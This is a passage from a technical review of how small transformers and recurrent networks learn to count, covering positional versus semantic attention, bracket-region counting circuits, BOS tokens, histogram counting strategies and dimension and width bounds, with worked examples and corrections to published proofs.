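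Later work also suggests that transformers can count without positional information. The small model that Shaffy and colleagues trained in 2026 does not depend on it, and neither does the proof that Sälzer and colleagues gave in 2025.

### Why recurrent networks do better

With a single layer, the LSTM scored 100% on all the tasks in the table. A simpler recurrent network also managed all of them except selective counting, where its best runs reached 85% to 95% depending on depth. Both networks can keep a running total, so counting to 51 takes only one more step than counting to 50. *What they do when in doubt* (2020) had already found that LSTM-based models can learn to count perfectly from a single training example.

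Newer recurrent designs did worse. Chang and Bisk tested S4, Mamba and RWKV, which simplify the state update so that training can process many tokens in parallel, and none of them generalised on every task. Mamba and RWKV stayed below 17% on modular counting at every depth, while S4 solved that task but reached only 73% on selective counting. Chang and Bisk suspect that the simpler updates caused these failures. If so, a model that reads one token at a time also needs a state update flexible enough to maintain a counter.

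### When attention learns positions and when it learns tokens

A model that has access to both positions and tokens could base its attention on either. Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024) study this choice in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*. They call attention positional if it depends on where tokens are and semantic if it depends on what they are.

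Their model is simple enough to calculate which solution fits the training data best. It has one attention layer with one head, its queries and keys share weights, and it reads sentences of two tokens. Each token is a random vector of d numbers. A second attention layer with fixed weights, called the teacher, produces the correct outputs. The teacher mixes two attention patterns in proportions set by a number ω between 0 and 1. At ω = 0, its attention depends only on the tokens, and at ω = 1 it depends only on their positions.

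Cui and colleagues find two competing solutions. In the positional solution, the learned weights line up with the position vectors and have nothing in common with the teacher's weights. In the semantic solution, they line up with the teacher's weights and not with the position vectors. The positional solution has the lower training loss when the ratio of the number of training examples to d is below a threshold, and the semantic solution has the lower loss above it. For very large d, the switch between them is abrupt.

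The threshold rises with ω, because a more positional teacher makes the influence of the tokens harder to detect. Cui and colleagues also compare the model with a linear layer that can only use positions. At ω = 0.3, the case they examine most closely, attention has a higher test error than the linear layer as long as attention's best solution is positional. Its error becomes lower only after the best solution becomes semantic, and sometimes only with still more data.

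The theory identifies which solution has the lowest loss but doesn't predict which one training will reach. To confirm the calculations, Cui and colleagues had to start training close to the solution they wanted, which for the semantic solution meant starting from the teacher's weights. From random starting points, training could end in either solution or get stuck in another. The experiments also compare separate models trained on different amounts of data, so they don't show one model switching during training.

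Cui and colleagues also found both kinds of attention in a counting model. They trained a one-layer transformer on the histogram task, with an alphabet of 15 tokens and sequences of length 15. During training, they held some weights at zero so that attention scores could depend only on positions in one version of the model and only on tokens in the other. With 35,000 training sequences, both versions reached about 99.9% accuracy on new sequences.

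In the semantic version, identical tokens attend more strongly to one another. In the positional version, the attention pattern is almost the same for every input. Each position gives extra weight to itself and spreads the rest evenly, and the feed-forward layer computes the count from the resulting average.

To check that these solutions were stable, Cui and colleagues added a little noise, released the frozen weights and trained for another 100 passes through the data. The weights moved by a distance of about 0.5, compared with about 160 during the original training, and the attention patterns stayed qualitatively the same. Two different ways of counting can therefore exist with the same architecture and amount of data. All these models used 35,000 sequences, so the experiment doesn't show that more data would favour one of them.

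### When position predicts the count

The positional histogram model cannot predict the count from the position, because the tokens are drawn at random and every position has the same distribution of correct answers. Position does help predict the count in other tasks, such as reporting the number of 1s so far when half of all tokens are 1s, where t/2 is a good estimate at position t.

Position alone predicts the count well by some measures and poorly by others. In random sequences where 0s and 1s are equally likely, the count at position 100 is typically within about 5 of 50. Over positions 1 to 100, position accounts for about 94% of the variance in the count, so a strong correlation between a model's internal vectors and the count is weak evidence that the model is counting. Requiring exact answers is a stricter test, because a guess of 50 at position 100 is right only about 8% of the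 time.

When all tokens are identical, even exact answers can't show whether a model counts tokens or reads their positions, because position and count are the same number. Most of Chang and Bisk's tasks use identical tokens. The random starting point prevents a model from learning a fixed answer for each position number, but the model can still get the count, apart from a constant, by subtracting the first position number from the current one. Chang and Bisk conclude that the successful models do this in modular counting. The vectors inside these models form ten clusters, one for each remainder when the position number is divided by 10.

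Chang and Bisk's selective task mixes ten kinds of token, and they adjusted the training data so that the total for each kind was spread evenly from 0 to 10. In this task, position gives little information about how often a particular kind of token has occurred.

Separating position from count in a trained model requires changing the density of the counted tokens. The table compares three rules that give the same result on an ordinary input of 100 tokens, half of them 1s.

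| Input | True count | Half the position | Share of 1s times 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens, 50 of them 1s | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 tokens, 20 of them 1s | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| 200 tokens, 20 of them 1s | 20 | 100 | 10 |

The second input exposes a model that relies on position, and the third also exposes one that multiplies the share by a fixed length. A wrong answer alone does not identify the model's method, because a model that does count may still fail on a density absent from its training data. An answer near 50 on the second input suggests that the model relies on position, but an answer of 27 could have several causes.

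## Counting inside marked regions: a learned two-stage circuit

To count the 1s inside a pair of brackets, a model must determine where each 1 lies and then turn an average back into a count. Golkar and colleagues trained small transformers on this task in 2024 and found that the best models do the first step in one attention layer and the second in the next.

### The experiment

Each training sequence has 512 tokens and four bracketed regions that don't overlap. Apart from the brackets, every token is a 0 or a 1 with equal probability. The model's encoder reads the sequence and computes a vector for each token. Its decoder receives four prompt tokens, one for each region, and gives one answer at each of them. The decoder's head takes its queries from the prompt tokens and its keys and values from the encoder (cross-attention). The read-out assigns a probability to every possible count.

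The encoder and the decoder each have one block with one attention head. The decoder has no feed-forward layer, so the scores for the possible counts are a weighted sum of contributions from the tokens it attends to.

A model can learn to count in some regions and not in others, so Golkar and colleagues scored the regions separately. They trained three models per configuration from different random starting points. Each model supplies four of the configuration's twelve accuracy figures, so the figures aren't independent. In the best models, the most probable count is correct almost 100% of the time, and the correct count is always among the five most probable.

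### The encoder labels each 1 with its region

Without positional encodings, all 1s start with the same vector, so the encoder has to add the number of the region each 1 is in. Golkar and colleagues call this contextual position, a position that has meaning only within the task.

The most accurate model has a BOS token and no positional encodings. In its encoder, the 1s attend only to the brackets before them, and an average over those brackets is enough to identify the region. A 1 in region k has k opening brackets and k − 1 closing brackets before it. If the head weights all brackets equally and ignores BOS, the opening brackets receive a share of k/(2k − 1).

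| Location of the 1 | Opening brackets before it | Closing brackets before it | Share of opening brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Region 2 | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Region 3 | 3 | 2 | 3/5 |
| Region 4 | 4 | 3 | 4/7 |
| Between regions or after the last | k | k | 1/2 |

In the sequence `[ 0 ] [ 1 0 1 ] 0 [ 1 ] 1 [ ] 0`, the two 1s in the second region get 2/3, the 1 in the third region gets 3/5, and the 1 after that region gets 1/2. The trained model shows the same pattern. When Golkar and colleagues plotted the head outputs of the 1s, the outputs from the four regions were separate, and those from all the 1s between regions fell on a single point. A 1 before the first bracket has no bracket to attend to, so its attention goes to other tokens, and its output also differs from the rest.

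The share doesn't depend on how many 0s and 1s the sequence contains, so the labels work at any length. The labels become harder to tell apart as the number of regions grows, because the shares for regions k and k + 1 differ by 1/(4k² − 1). The difference is 1/3 between the first two regions but only 1/399 between the tenth and eleventh. Golkar and colleagues state that one layer with a causal mask can label any number of regions, but this requires unlimited numerical precision.

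The decoder also can't use the labels yet, because they lie on a straight line. An attention score is a linear function of the vector that supplies the key, so along a line it is always highest at one of the two ends, here region 1 and the space between regions. No query could single out region 2, 3 or 4. The encoder's feed-forward layer can solve this by bending the line into a curve, so that each region lies farthest out in some direction. The trained model probably does this, since Golkar and colleagues found the regions more spread out in the decoder's keys than in the output of the encoder's head.

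### The decoder measures the 1s against BOS

For each prompt token, the decoder's head attends to the 1s in the corresponding region and to BOS. If the region contains n 1s, the model's output is approximately

$$f(n) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(n\,a(1)\,v(1) + a(\mathrm{BOS})\,v(\mathrm{BOS})\big).$$

Here a(1) is the attention weight on a single 1, and a(BOS) is the weight on BOS. The vectors v(1) and v(BOS) contain the scores that each token contributes to each possible count. The softmax turns the combined scores into probabilities. Golkar and colleagues compared this formula with the trained model's output for several values of n and found a close match, which is good evidence that the other tokens contribute little.

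The attention weights also depend on n. If a 1 gets r times the weight of BOS, then

$$n\,a(1) = \frac{rn}{rn+1}, \qquad a(\mathrm{BOS}) = \frac{1}{rn+1}.$$

For r = 1, the weight on BOS follows the 1/(c + 1) rule. The scores in one of the two vectors rise with the count, and those in the other fall, so their weighted sum can peak in between. As n grows, attention moves from BOS to the 1s, and the peak moves to a higher count.

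Without a BOS token or a substitute, the head would average n identical values, so the output would be softmax(v(1)) no matter how many 1s the region contained.

An invented example shows why the peak widens. Let r be 1, and for each possible count m let a 1 contribute 8m and BOS contribute −4m². The score for m is then

$$\frac{8nm - 4m^2}{n+1} = \frac{4n^2 - 4(m-n)^2}{n+1}.$$

The score is highest at m = n, so the most probable answer is correct. An answer that is off by one scores 4/(n + 1) less, and this difference shrinks as n grows.

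| Number of 1s | Score lost by an answer off by one | Its probability relative to the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 37% |
| 9 | 0.4 | 67% |
| 99 | 0.04 | 96% |

The peak at 99 is five times as wide as the peak at 3, so when n is large, a small error in the attention weights can make a neighbouring count the most probable answer. To keep the width constant, v(1) would have to rise more and more steeply, roughly in proportion to the count, which requires larger and larger numbers. Golkar and colleagues observed the widening in their trained model and describe it as a side effect of this particular solution.

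Shaffy and colleagues gave a more general account in 2026. In their space-counting model, the head output for n spaces and no letters lies a fraction n/(n + γ) of the way from the boundary symbol's vector to the space's vector, where γ is the weight of the boundary symbol relative to one space. The steps between neighbouring counts shrink as n grows, as they do here with γ = 1/r. Shaffy and colleagues also show that a classification read-out can handle these shrinking steps without larger parameters, but in their constructions the smallest margin by which the correct count outscores the others shrinks as the maximum length grows.

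### Bias tokens that are constant only in training

Every training sequence contains exactly four closing brackets, so they can serve as a bias token, like BOS. The most accurate model that Golkar and colleagues trained without BOS or positional encodings uses them this way. Its encoder works much like the one described above, and its decoder attends to the 1s in the region and to the closing brackets. The brackets contribute almost the same scores as BOS does in the other model.

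This model fails when the input has three regions. Suppose each closing bracket gets w times the weight of a 1. In training, the 1s in a region receive a share of n/(n + 4w). With three regions, the share rises to

$$\frac{n}{n+3w} = \frac{\tfrac{4}{3}n}{\tfrac{4}{3}n + 4w},$$

which is the share that 4n/3 ones would have received in training. A region with twelve 1s should therefore produce the answer 16. The labels from the encoder are still correct, because they depend only on earlier brackets, so the whole error comes from the bias token. Shortening the sequence does no harm as long as it still has four regions.

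Other models use the 0s, whose number is roughly constant in training because they make up about half of the 512 tokens. At length 300, the number of 0s drops from about 256 to about 150. The same calculation then gives counts about 1.7 times too high, so a region with ten 1s should produce the answer 17. With three regions and 512 tokens, the number of 0s hardly changes, and these models still work.

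| Bias token | Number in training | With three regions | At length 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | 1 | 1, count correct | 1, count correct |
| Closing brackets | 4 | 3, count 1.33 times too high | 4, count correct |
| 0s | about 256 | about 256, count roughly correct | about 150, count 1.7 times too high |

The factors in the table follow from the mechanism, which also agrees with Golkar and colleagues' results on which models fail in which test. The mechanism also implies that a model using the 0s can't count exactly, even on its training data. The number of 0s typically varies by about 11, or 4%, from one sequence to the next, which is enough to shift a count of 30 by more than one.

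A model given a BOS token may not use it. Golkar and colleagues also examined models whose decoder has a feed-forward layer, and the one they describe ignores BOS and relies on the closing brackets. This is understandable because every training sequence has four regions, so the number of closing brackets is as constant as the number of BOS tokens, and the training loss doesn't favor BOS.

In their proof that the task is solvable, Golkar and colleagues use a solution that would have passed both tests. They measure the 1s against the opening bracket of the same region, and every region has exactly one such bracket, whatever the sequence length or number of regions. None of the trained models they describe in detail uses this solution. Training on sequences with varying lengths and numbers of regions would penalise the solutions that fail, but they kept both fixed. They also left open why training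 arrives at one solution rather than another.

Later work found BOS useful in other tasks that depend on averages. In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025), small transformers learned to predict coin tosses, and how closely they matched the theoretical optimum depended critically on a BOS token. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) describes a hand-built transformer that predicts the next token from what followed similar passages earlier in the sequence. In it, BOS acts as a fixed number of imaginary observations, which keeps the prediction from relying too heavily on one or two real ones. BOS likewise contributes a fixed amount in the counting model, so the real tokens outweigh it more as they accumulate.

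### How the encodings compare

The most accurate models have no positional encodings, but training without them often fails to reach a good solution. Training with rotary encoding succeeds much more often, and more of the rotary models keep their accuracy when the input has three regions.

The best rotary model uses the same circuit as the best model without encodings. Its encoder attention comes mainly from the pairs of dimensions that rotate most slowly. With common settings and a head of 64 dimensions, the slowest pair turns by only about 0.07 radians over 512 positions. This changes the dot product of two aligned vectors by about 0.2%, so brackets get almost the same weight wherever they are. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) describes a language model that similarly uses slow rotations for attention that depends on what a token is. It also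 argues that such attention can't stay reliable over very long inputs, because even a slow rotation eventually adds up.

Rotary encoding did worst in Chang and Bisk's selective counting task, but this doesn't necessarily conflict with Golkar and colleagues' result. Chang and Bisk tested on sequences longer than those in training, whereas Golkar and colleagues tested only on the training length and shorter sequences.

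Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, offer a possible reason why models without positional encodings are harder to train. At the start of training, all token vectors are nearly alike, so attention without encodings is close to uniform in every layer and learns to favour particular positions only slowly. Rotary encoding makes attention uneven from the beginning. Their analysis covers attention to positions in language models, but the counting circuit attends to particular tokens, so this may explain only part of the difference. They also found that a language model trained with rotary encoding can work without it after a short period of further training, and can then handle longer inputs. Nobody appears to have tried this on the bracket task.

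Other studies report the same trade-off. In *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025), a modified transformer had to track a series of swaps. Without rotary encoding, it stayed at chance level when trained directly on 256 swaps, but reached 100% when the training length grew step by step from 32 to 256. *Fractional Rotation, Full Potential?* (2026) finds that language models without encodings train more slowly and can have sudden jumps in the loss. Rotating as few as 10% of the dimensions can match full rotary encoding. This leaves many dimensions unaffected by positional encoding, which ought to suit a circuit that must ignore position, though the study doesn't include counting.

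Absolute encodings lead to much worse results, even though they give the model more information. In the best such model, the 1s still attend more to the brackets, but attention in both the encoder and the decoder is also stronger at particular positions. No position is special in this task, so this can only distort the average. Golkar and colleagues call the result an ad hoc estimate of the count and could not work out the exact algorithm.

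With ALiBi, performance depends on how steeply attention falls with distance. Golkar and colleagues tried slopes from 1 to 0.01 for their single head and found that smaller slopes work better, as expected, since a slope of 0 is equivalent to no positional encoding. At the steep end, the models never did better than chance. The labelling stage suggests a reason. If attention falls off quickly, nearly all the attention that a 1 inside a region gives to brackets goes to the nearest one, which opened its region. The share going to opening brackets is then close to 100% in all four regions, so the label shows that the 1 is inside a region but not which one.

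### Why models without a causal mask fail

All the models without a causal mask performed very poorly. This is unavoidable for those without positional encodings. Every 1 attends to all four opening and all four closing brackets, so the share of opening brackets is 1/2 everywhere. More generally, the decoder would give the same answer for `[ 1 ]` and `[ ] 1`, because the two inputs contain the same tokens.

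Absolute encodings could in principle take the place of the mask, but Golkar and colleagues prove that this requires vectors with at least as many dimensions as the sequence has tokens. Their printed proof assumes that the last token attends only to itself, which isn't what a causal mask does. The result still holds if the scores have to be 1 for visible tokens and 0 for hidden ones. For three tokens, these scores are

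$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

No row of the table is a linear combination of the others. Dot products of two-dimensional queries and keys can't produce such a table, because any three two-dimensional queries are linearly dependent, and so are their rows of scores. For the same reason, a sequence of 512 tokens needs 512 dimensions. But the proof applies only to exact copies of this pattern, so a model could still identify the regions with a less regular pattern that favours earlier brackets.

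Golkar and colleagues also argue that ALiBi and rotary encoding can't replace the mask because they treat earlier and later tokens at the same distance alike. This is true of ALiBi if its penalty is the same in both directions, but not of rotary encoding, whose scores depend on the signed difference between two positions, as the formula in Gelberg and colleagues shows. With the query (1, 0), the key (0, 1) and a rotation of 0.1 radians per position, a token ten positions earlier scores 0.84 and a token ten positions later scores −0.84. So a model with rotary encoding and no mask can tell the two directions apart, and if it fails at this task, the cause must be something else, such as difficulty in training.

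### Language models and later studies

Golkar and colleagues also gave the task to GPT-4o, a leading language model in 2024, with four solved examples in the prompt and 30 test sequences. When it answered directly, it got 19% of the counts right at length 128 and 2% at length 512. They then prompted it to copy out each region and write the running total after every token, so that it could count up from the previous total in its own text instead of tallying the whole region at once. Accuracy rose to 94% at length 128 but only to 21% at length 512. At length 512, the model got 67% of the counts right in the first region and none in the second or fourth, so it may have had trouble finding or copying the later regions as well as counting in them.

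Splitting a long input can help language models in another way, by keeping each count small. According to Shaffy and colleagues, Hasani and colleagues found in 2026 that these models build up counts across their layers and lose precision when the counts are large. Accuracy recovered when the model counted smaller parts of the input separately. The same approach would suit the bracket model, because its widening peak makes several small counts easier to read off than one large one.

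In the bracket task, the model always counts 1s, whereas in the histogram task the token to count varies. *Counting in Small Transformers* (Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborova, 2025) identifies two strategies for the histogram task, one based on comparing tokens and the other on a stored inventory of the alphabet.

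## Counting every token's repeats: comparison in attention or a stored list in the feed-forward layer

In the histogram task, the model outputs, for each position, how often that position's token occurs in the sequence. Behrens and colleagues call the two strategies relation-based and inventory-based counting. In relation-based counting, attention compares the tokens with each other, and each position collects the tokens equal to its own. In inventory-based counting, attention averages all the tokens regardless of what they are. The feed-forward layer, which stores the whole alphabet, then extracts the count for the position's own token.

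An earlier version of the same paper, *Understanding Counting in Small Transformers*, describes the models. Each has one layer and no positional encodings, and uses the token embeddings as values. The residual connection adds the position's own embedding to the head output. A feed-forward layer with p hidden neurons then computes a score for each possible count. Below, T is the number of symbols in the alphabet, L is the number of tokens in the sequence, and d is the embedding dimension.

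### Comparing tokens in attention

If d is at least T, all the symbols can have embeddings of length 1 at right angles to each other. The dot product of two embeddings is then 1 for equal symbols and 0 for different ones, so the attention scores show which symbols match. The simplest version of the strategy uses these scores directly as weights, without a softmax. The embedding of BOS is the sum of all T symbol embeddings. Its dot product with each of them is 1, so every position gives BOS a weight of 1, the same weight it gives each matching symbol.

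With the alphabet A, B, C, D, the embedding of BOS is (1, 1, 1, 1). The second position of A B D D B B holds a B. Its vector after attention is the sum of its own embedding, three matching embeddings and BOS:

$$(0,1,0,0) + 3\,(0,1,0,0) + (1,1,1,1) = (1,5,1,1).$$

The dot product of this vector with BOS is 8. The other positions work the same way.

| Token at the position | Count | Vector after attention | Dot product with BOS |
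|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | (3, 1, 1, 1) | 6 |
| D | 2 | (1, 1, 1, 4) | 7 |
| B | 3 | (1, 5, 1, 1) | 8 |

BOS contributes T to the dot product, the matches contribute the count, and the residual connection contributes 1, so the result is always T + count + 1. A single hidden neuron can compute the dot product and subtract T + 1. (One appendix subtracts only T, which leaves the count plus one, but the output layer can correct for that.) If h is the neuron's output, the output layer can score each possible count c as 2ch − c², which is highest for the c closest to h.

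The same neuron works whichever symbol the position holds, because all symbols have the same dot product with BOS. One neuron is therefore enough for an alphabet of any size, as long as d is large enough. Without a softmax, the model could work without BOS, because the matches and the residual connection would still give count + 1 along the direction (1, 1, 1, 1).

### What softmax changes

Softmax makes the weights at each position sum to 1, which removes the count from the shared direction. Suppose there is no BOS and a match gets three times the weight of any other token. At a position that holds a B, the three Bs receive 9/12 of the attention, the A 1/12 and the two Ds 2/12. The dot product of this average with (1, 1, 1, 1) is 1, because every embedding in the average has a dot product of 1 with that vector. Adding the residual connection gives 2, and the result is also 2 at positions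 that hold an A or a D.

Attending more sharply to the matches makes counting harder. If the head attends only to the three Bs, it outputs the embedding of B, just as it would for one B.

BOS solves the problem because its dot product with the shared direction is T instead of 1. If a position gives BOS the attention weight β, the total is

$$1 + (1-\beta) + T\beta = 2 + (T-1)\beta.$$

When the head attends equally to BOS and the matches, and to nothing else, β is 1/(count + 1), as in the earlier constructions. For the four-letter alphabet, the totals are 3.5 for the A, 3 for the Ds and 2.75 for the Bs. The totals fall as the count rises, so one hidden neuron is again enough.

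The paper that introduced RASP and its `selector_width` operation predicted that a one-layer, one-head transformer would need a BOS token for the histogram task. Behrens and colleagues show that it doesn't, because a model with softmax attention and no BOS token can still count using an inventory stored in the feed-forward layer.

### A stored list in the feed-forward layer

In the sequence A B D D B B, uniform attention returns the counts of A, B, C and D divided by 6, which gives (1/6, 3/6, 0, 2/6) at every position. The residual connection then adds 1 to the entry for the position's own token, marking which count to report there. At each B, the vector becomes (1/6, 9/6, 0, 2/6).

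The feed-forward layer can use one hidden neuron for each symbol. Each neuron takes its symbol's entry, subtracts 1 and replaces a negative result with zero. Every other symbol's share is below 1 because the position's own token takes up part of the sequence, so only the neuron for B stays active. It outputs 3/6, and multiplying by the sequence length gives 3.

This requires T hidden neurons and a known length, but attention doesn't have to compare tokens, and its weights can be the same for every input. The positional histogram model of Cui and colleagues also spreads its attention almost evenly, and its feed-forward layer does the rest of the computation.

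Softmax attention that compares tokens can give matching tokens a larger share. In the example with a ratio of three to one, B's share at its own positions was 9/12 instead of 3/6. The share still depends on the count, but reading it requires a separate neuron aligned with each symbol. This is why the constructions with softmax and no BOS need an inventory. The argument shows that the shared direction carries no information about the count, but it doesn't prove that every possible solution needs T neurons.

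### Training on 32 symbols

To find out whether training reaches these solutions, Behrens and colleagues trained models on sequences of ten tokens from an alphabet of 32. Some models used dot-product attention, with or without BOS. Others used linear mixing, in which the attention weights are a learned 10 × 10 table that doesn't depend on the input. They trained each of these three designs with and without softmax.

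| Attention weights | Softmax | BOS | Strategy in the construction | Hidden neurons needed if d ≥ T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for every input | With or without | No | Inventory | T |
| From comparing tokens | Without | With or without | Relation | 1 |
| From comparing tokens | With | No | Inventory | T |
| From comparing tokens | With | Yes | Relation | 1 |

For each of the six designs, they tried 14 embedding sizes and 14 hidden sizes between 1 and 128 and trained every combination five times, for a total of 5,880 runs. Each run consisted of 500 training rounds with 10,000 new sequences per round, followed by a test on 3,000 sequences.

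Behrens and colleagues first chose how the ten tokens split into groups of equal tokens, then assigned a symbol to each group. If they had drawn each token independently from the 32 symbols, about 75% of tokens would have occurred only once, and a model could have been right that often by always outputting 1.

Consistent with the constructions, trained models with a relation-based construction reach high accuracy with few hidden neurons, whereas the others need a much larger hidden layer. A second experiment with 64 symbols and sequences of 15 tokens showed the same pattern.

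Behrens and colleagues also report that the relation-based designs need fewer total parameters to reach high or perfect accuracy. At d = 32, reducing the hidden layer from 32 neurons to one saves 1,333 parameters, but the query and key matrices have 2,048, compared with 100 in the table of a linear mixing model. The smaller hidden layer therefore doesn't fully explain the advantage over linear mixing, which probably comes from models that succeed with d below 32.

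### What inspection of the trained models can establish

Behrens and colleagues also looked inside trained models, because high accuracy alone doesn't show how a model counts. In models with softmax and BOS, the attention weight a position gives to BOS is a proxy for the count of the token at that position, as the relation-based construction predicts.

Behrens and colleagues tested for an inventory by feeding mixtures of token embeddings directly into the feed-forward layer. This bypassed attention and let them vary each token's share freely. If the layer has stored an inventory, its output should depend on the share of the token at the current position, not on how the rest is divided among the other tokens. They conclude from their inspections that both mechanisms, comparison in attention and the stored inventory, form during training.

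Zsámboki and colleagues objected in February 2025 that this work gives example implementations of the two strategies but doesn't prove that the models learn them. They cited the 2024 version, and Behrens and colleagues last revised the paper in May 2025. But the 2024 version already included inspections of trained models, so the disagreement is at least partly about what counts as proof. By their own account, Behrens and colleagues rely mainly on direct inspection, whereas many other studies intervene in a model and observe how its output changes. Finding that the BOS weight varies with the count shows that the feed-forward layer has access to the count, but isn't enough by itself to show that the layer uses it.

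In some designs, the architecture rules out one of the two methods. A linear mixing model can't compare tokens in attention because its mixing weights are the same for every input, so it has to compare them in the feed-forward layer. A model with one hidden neuron can't have a separate neuron for each of 32 symbols. If it still counts correctly, the vector at each position must contain the count along a single direction that works for all the symbols.

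A model between these extremes, such as one with BOS, softmax, 32 dimensions and 32 hidden neurons, could use either strategy or a mixture of the two. Behrens and colleagues leave open which strategy models tend to learn.

### Fewer dimensions than symbols

When d is smaller than T, the embeddings can't all be at right angles, so some pairs of different symbols have nonzero dot products. For example, three symbols in two dimensions can at best point 120 degrees apart, with dot products of −1/2. Some of the trained models still reach perfect accuracy with d below T.

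They can do so because the answer is a whole number. Suppose attention compares tokens without a softmax, and a neuron reads the result along the embedding of the position's own symbol. A match has a weight of 1 and contributes 1. A different token with an overlap of M has a weight of M, and its embedding counts for M along this direction, so it contributes M². With the three symbols above, the estimate for a in the sequence a a b c is

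$$2 + 2\cdot\tfrac14 = 2.5.$$

Contributions of M² are never negative, so the error can only raise the estimate. As long as the total error is below 1, rounding down gives the correct count, here 2. But the sequence a b b b b gives 1 + 4/4 = 2 for a, which appears only once.

The worst case is one token among L − 1 copies of the symbol that overlaps most with it, so the method works if (L − 1)M² is less than 1. An inequality published by Lloyd Welch in 1974 limits how small the largest overlap M can be for T vectors in d dimensions:

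$$M^2 \ge \frac{T-d}{d\,(T-1)}.$$

Combining the two conditions gives

$$d > \frac{T(L-1)}{T+L-2}.$$

For T = 32 and L = 10, the right-hand side is 288/40 = 7.2, so d must be at least 8, although the paper gives 7. In seven dimensions, M² is at least 0.115, so nine other tokens could add 1.04, just above the limit. In eight dimensions, the inequality allows an error as low as 0.87, but it doesn't guarantee that 32 vectors with so little overlap exist.

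Attention with a softmax suppresses the overlap between symbols much more strongly than attention without one. Suppose two symbols have an overlap of 0.5. Without a softmax, a non-match has half the weight of a match, even if the model doubles all the scores. With a softmax, the ratio depends on the difference between the scores. If a match scores 10 and a non-match 5, the match gets about 148 times the weight, and doubling both scores increases the ratio to about 22,000.

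Embeddings then only need to be different enough for the model to enlarge the gap. One way to achieve this is to give each symbol its own pattern of +1s and −1s. Six entries allow 64 patterns. The dot product of a pattern with itself is 6, and with any other pattern it is at most 4. The bound that Behrens and colleagues give for softmax with BOS has this logarithmic form:

$$d \ge \lceil \log_2(T+1)\rceil + 2,$$

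where the brackets mean rounding up. Here, too, the paper prints 7 for T = 32, but the formula gives 6 + 2 = 8. Five entries would provide exactly 32 patterns, so the printed number would be right if BOS needed no pattern of its own. The experiment can't settle the matter because the grid includes models with six and eight dimensions but none with seven.

According to Behrens and colleagues, softmax attention without BOS doesn't need the two extra dimensions. But it can't suppress the other tokens completely, because attending only to the matches would lose the count. With BOS, stronger suppression brings β closer to 1/(count + 1). This fits Behrens and colleagues' finding that softmax and BOS make models more robust when the embeddings are small.

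### Counting one queried token

In Query Count, the model only has to count how many times the last token appears in the sequence, including that last occurrence. The latest version of *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, by Yehudai and colleagues, describes two solutions. One closely resembles an inventory and the other a comparison.

The histogram solution assigns each symbol its own dimension, so d must be at least T. A uniform head collects all the counts. The residual connection preserves the last token, so the feed-forward layer can extract that token's count. Yehudai and colleagues write the head output as a sum of embeddings, but softmax attention returns an average, so recovering the counts also requires the sequence length. They conclude in an appendix that counting at varying lengths requires positional information, because a layer without it gives the same output for a sequence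 and for two copies of that sequence in a row. A BOS token removes this obstacle, as it does for the strings 10 and 1100.

If T is at least 2d, the histogram solution makes errors that grow with the square root of the sequence length. For example, with 128 symbols in 64 dimensions, some pair of symbols must overlap by at least 1/√127, or about 0.089. If a sequence of 64 tokens contained 32 copies of each, the copies of one symbol would shift the count of the other by about 2.8.

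Their second solution, CountAttend, avoids the overlap by comparing tokens in attention. The last token attends only to tokens equal to itself, so each of the c matches gets weight 1/c. A positional encoding marks the last token with an extra entry of 1. After attention, this entry holds the last token's weight, 1/c, which the feed-forward layer inverts to get c.

In a a b b a c c d a, the last token, a, has four matches, including itself. The marked entry becomes 1/4, and the feed-forward layer should output 4. The marked token has the same function as BOS, since exactly one appears in every input. For a count of c, the weight is 1/c instead of 1/(c + 1) because the marked token is itself one of the matches.

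The dimension d only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of symbols. But softmax never gives other tokens a weight of exactly zero. If a match scores s and different symbols have an overlap of at most J, keeping the error in the recovered count below one half requires

$$s \ge \frac{\ln(2L)}{1-J}.$$

The required score increases slowly with sequence length. With J = 0.5, it is about 10.6 for 100 tokens and about 19.8 for 10,000 tokens.

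### How large the inversion has to be

Recovering the count c from an attention weight of 1/c is harder. Yehudai and colleagues use four hidden neurons for each possible count k. Each group of four outputs k when the attention weight lies between 1/(k + 1/2) and 1/(k − 1/2), and zero otherwise, apart from narrow transitions at the edges. Counting up to 100 therefore takes 400 neurons. They also state that the width of any feed-forward layer with one hidden layer must grow in proportion to the input length, so no such layer can do much better.

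The proof of this lower bound contains an error. It assumes that a single straight segment can't give correct answers for counts that are three apart. This is false for larger counts. Consider the line

$$y = 181.55 - 8200\,x.$$

The segment gives 99.55 at x = 1/100, about 91.44 at x = 1/91 and 81.55 at x = 1/82. Its value rounds to the correct count for every count from 82 to 100, so one segment covers 19 counts.

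A segment near a count of c can cover roughly 2√c counts, so the number of segments grows only with the square root of the length. Ten segments are enough for counts from 1 to 100. The width of the feed-forward layer therefore limits counting much less than the paper claims. The slope of −8200 still makes the answer very sensitive to errors in the attention weight.

### Vocabulary, dimension and length

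A different construction might avoid the weaknesses of both solutions, so Yehudai and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to Query Count in general. They consider N copies of one symbol, followed by a query. The correct count is N higher if the query is the same symbol than if it is a different one. When two symbols have nearly identical embeddings, swapping one for the other in the N copies barely changes the network's input but changes the correct answer by N.

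Let R be the maximum length of an embedding and K the most by which the network can amplify a small difference in its input. The proof shows that for at least one such input, the error is at least

$$\frac{N}{2} - \frac{K R}{T^{1/d}-1}.$$

The second term comes from the packing argument that many vectors in few dimensions can't all be far apart. A larger vocabulary increases T^{1/d} and shrinks the second term, which raises the minimum error. The accompanying text instead states that T^{1/d} approaches 1 as the vocabulary grows, which would make the bound meaningless. The conclusion that a larger vocabulary raises the minimum error is still correct.

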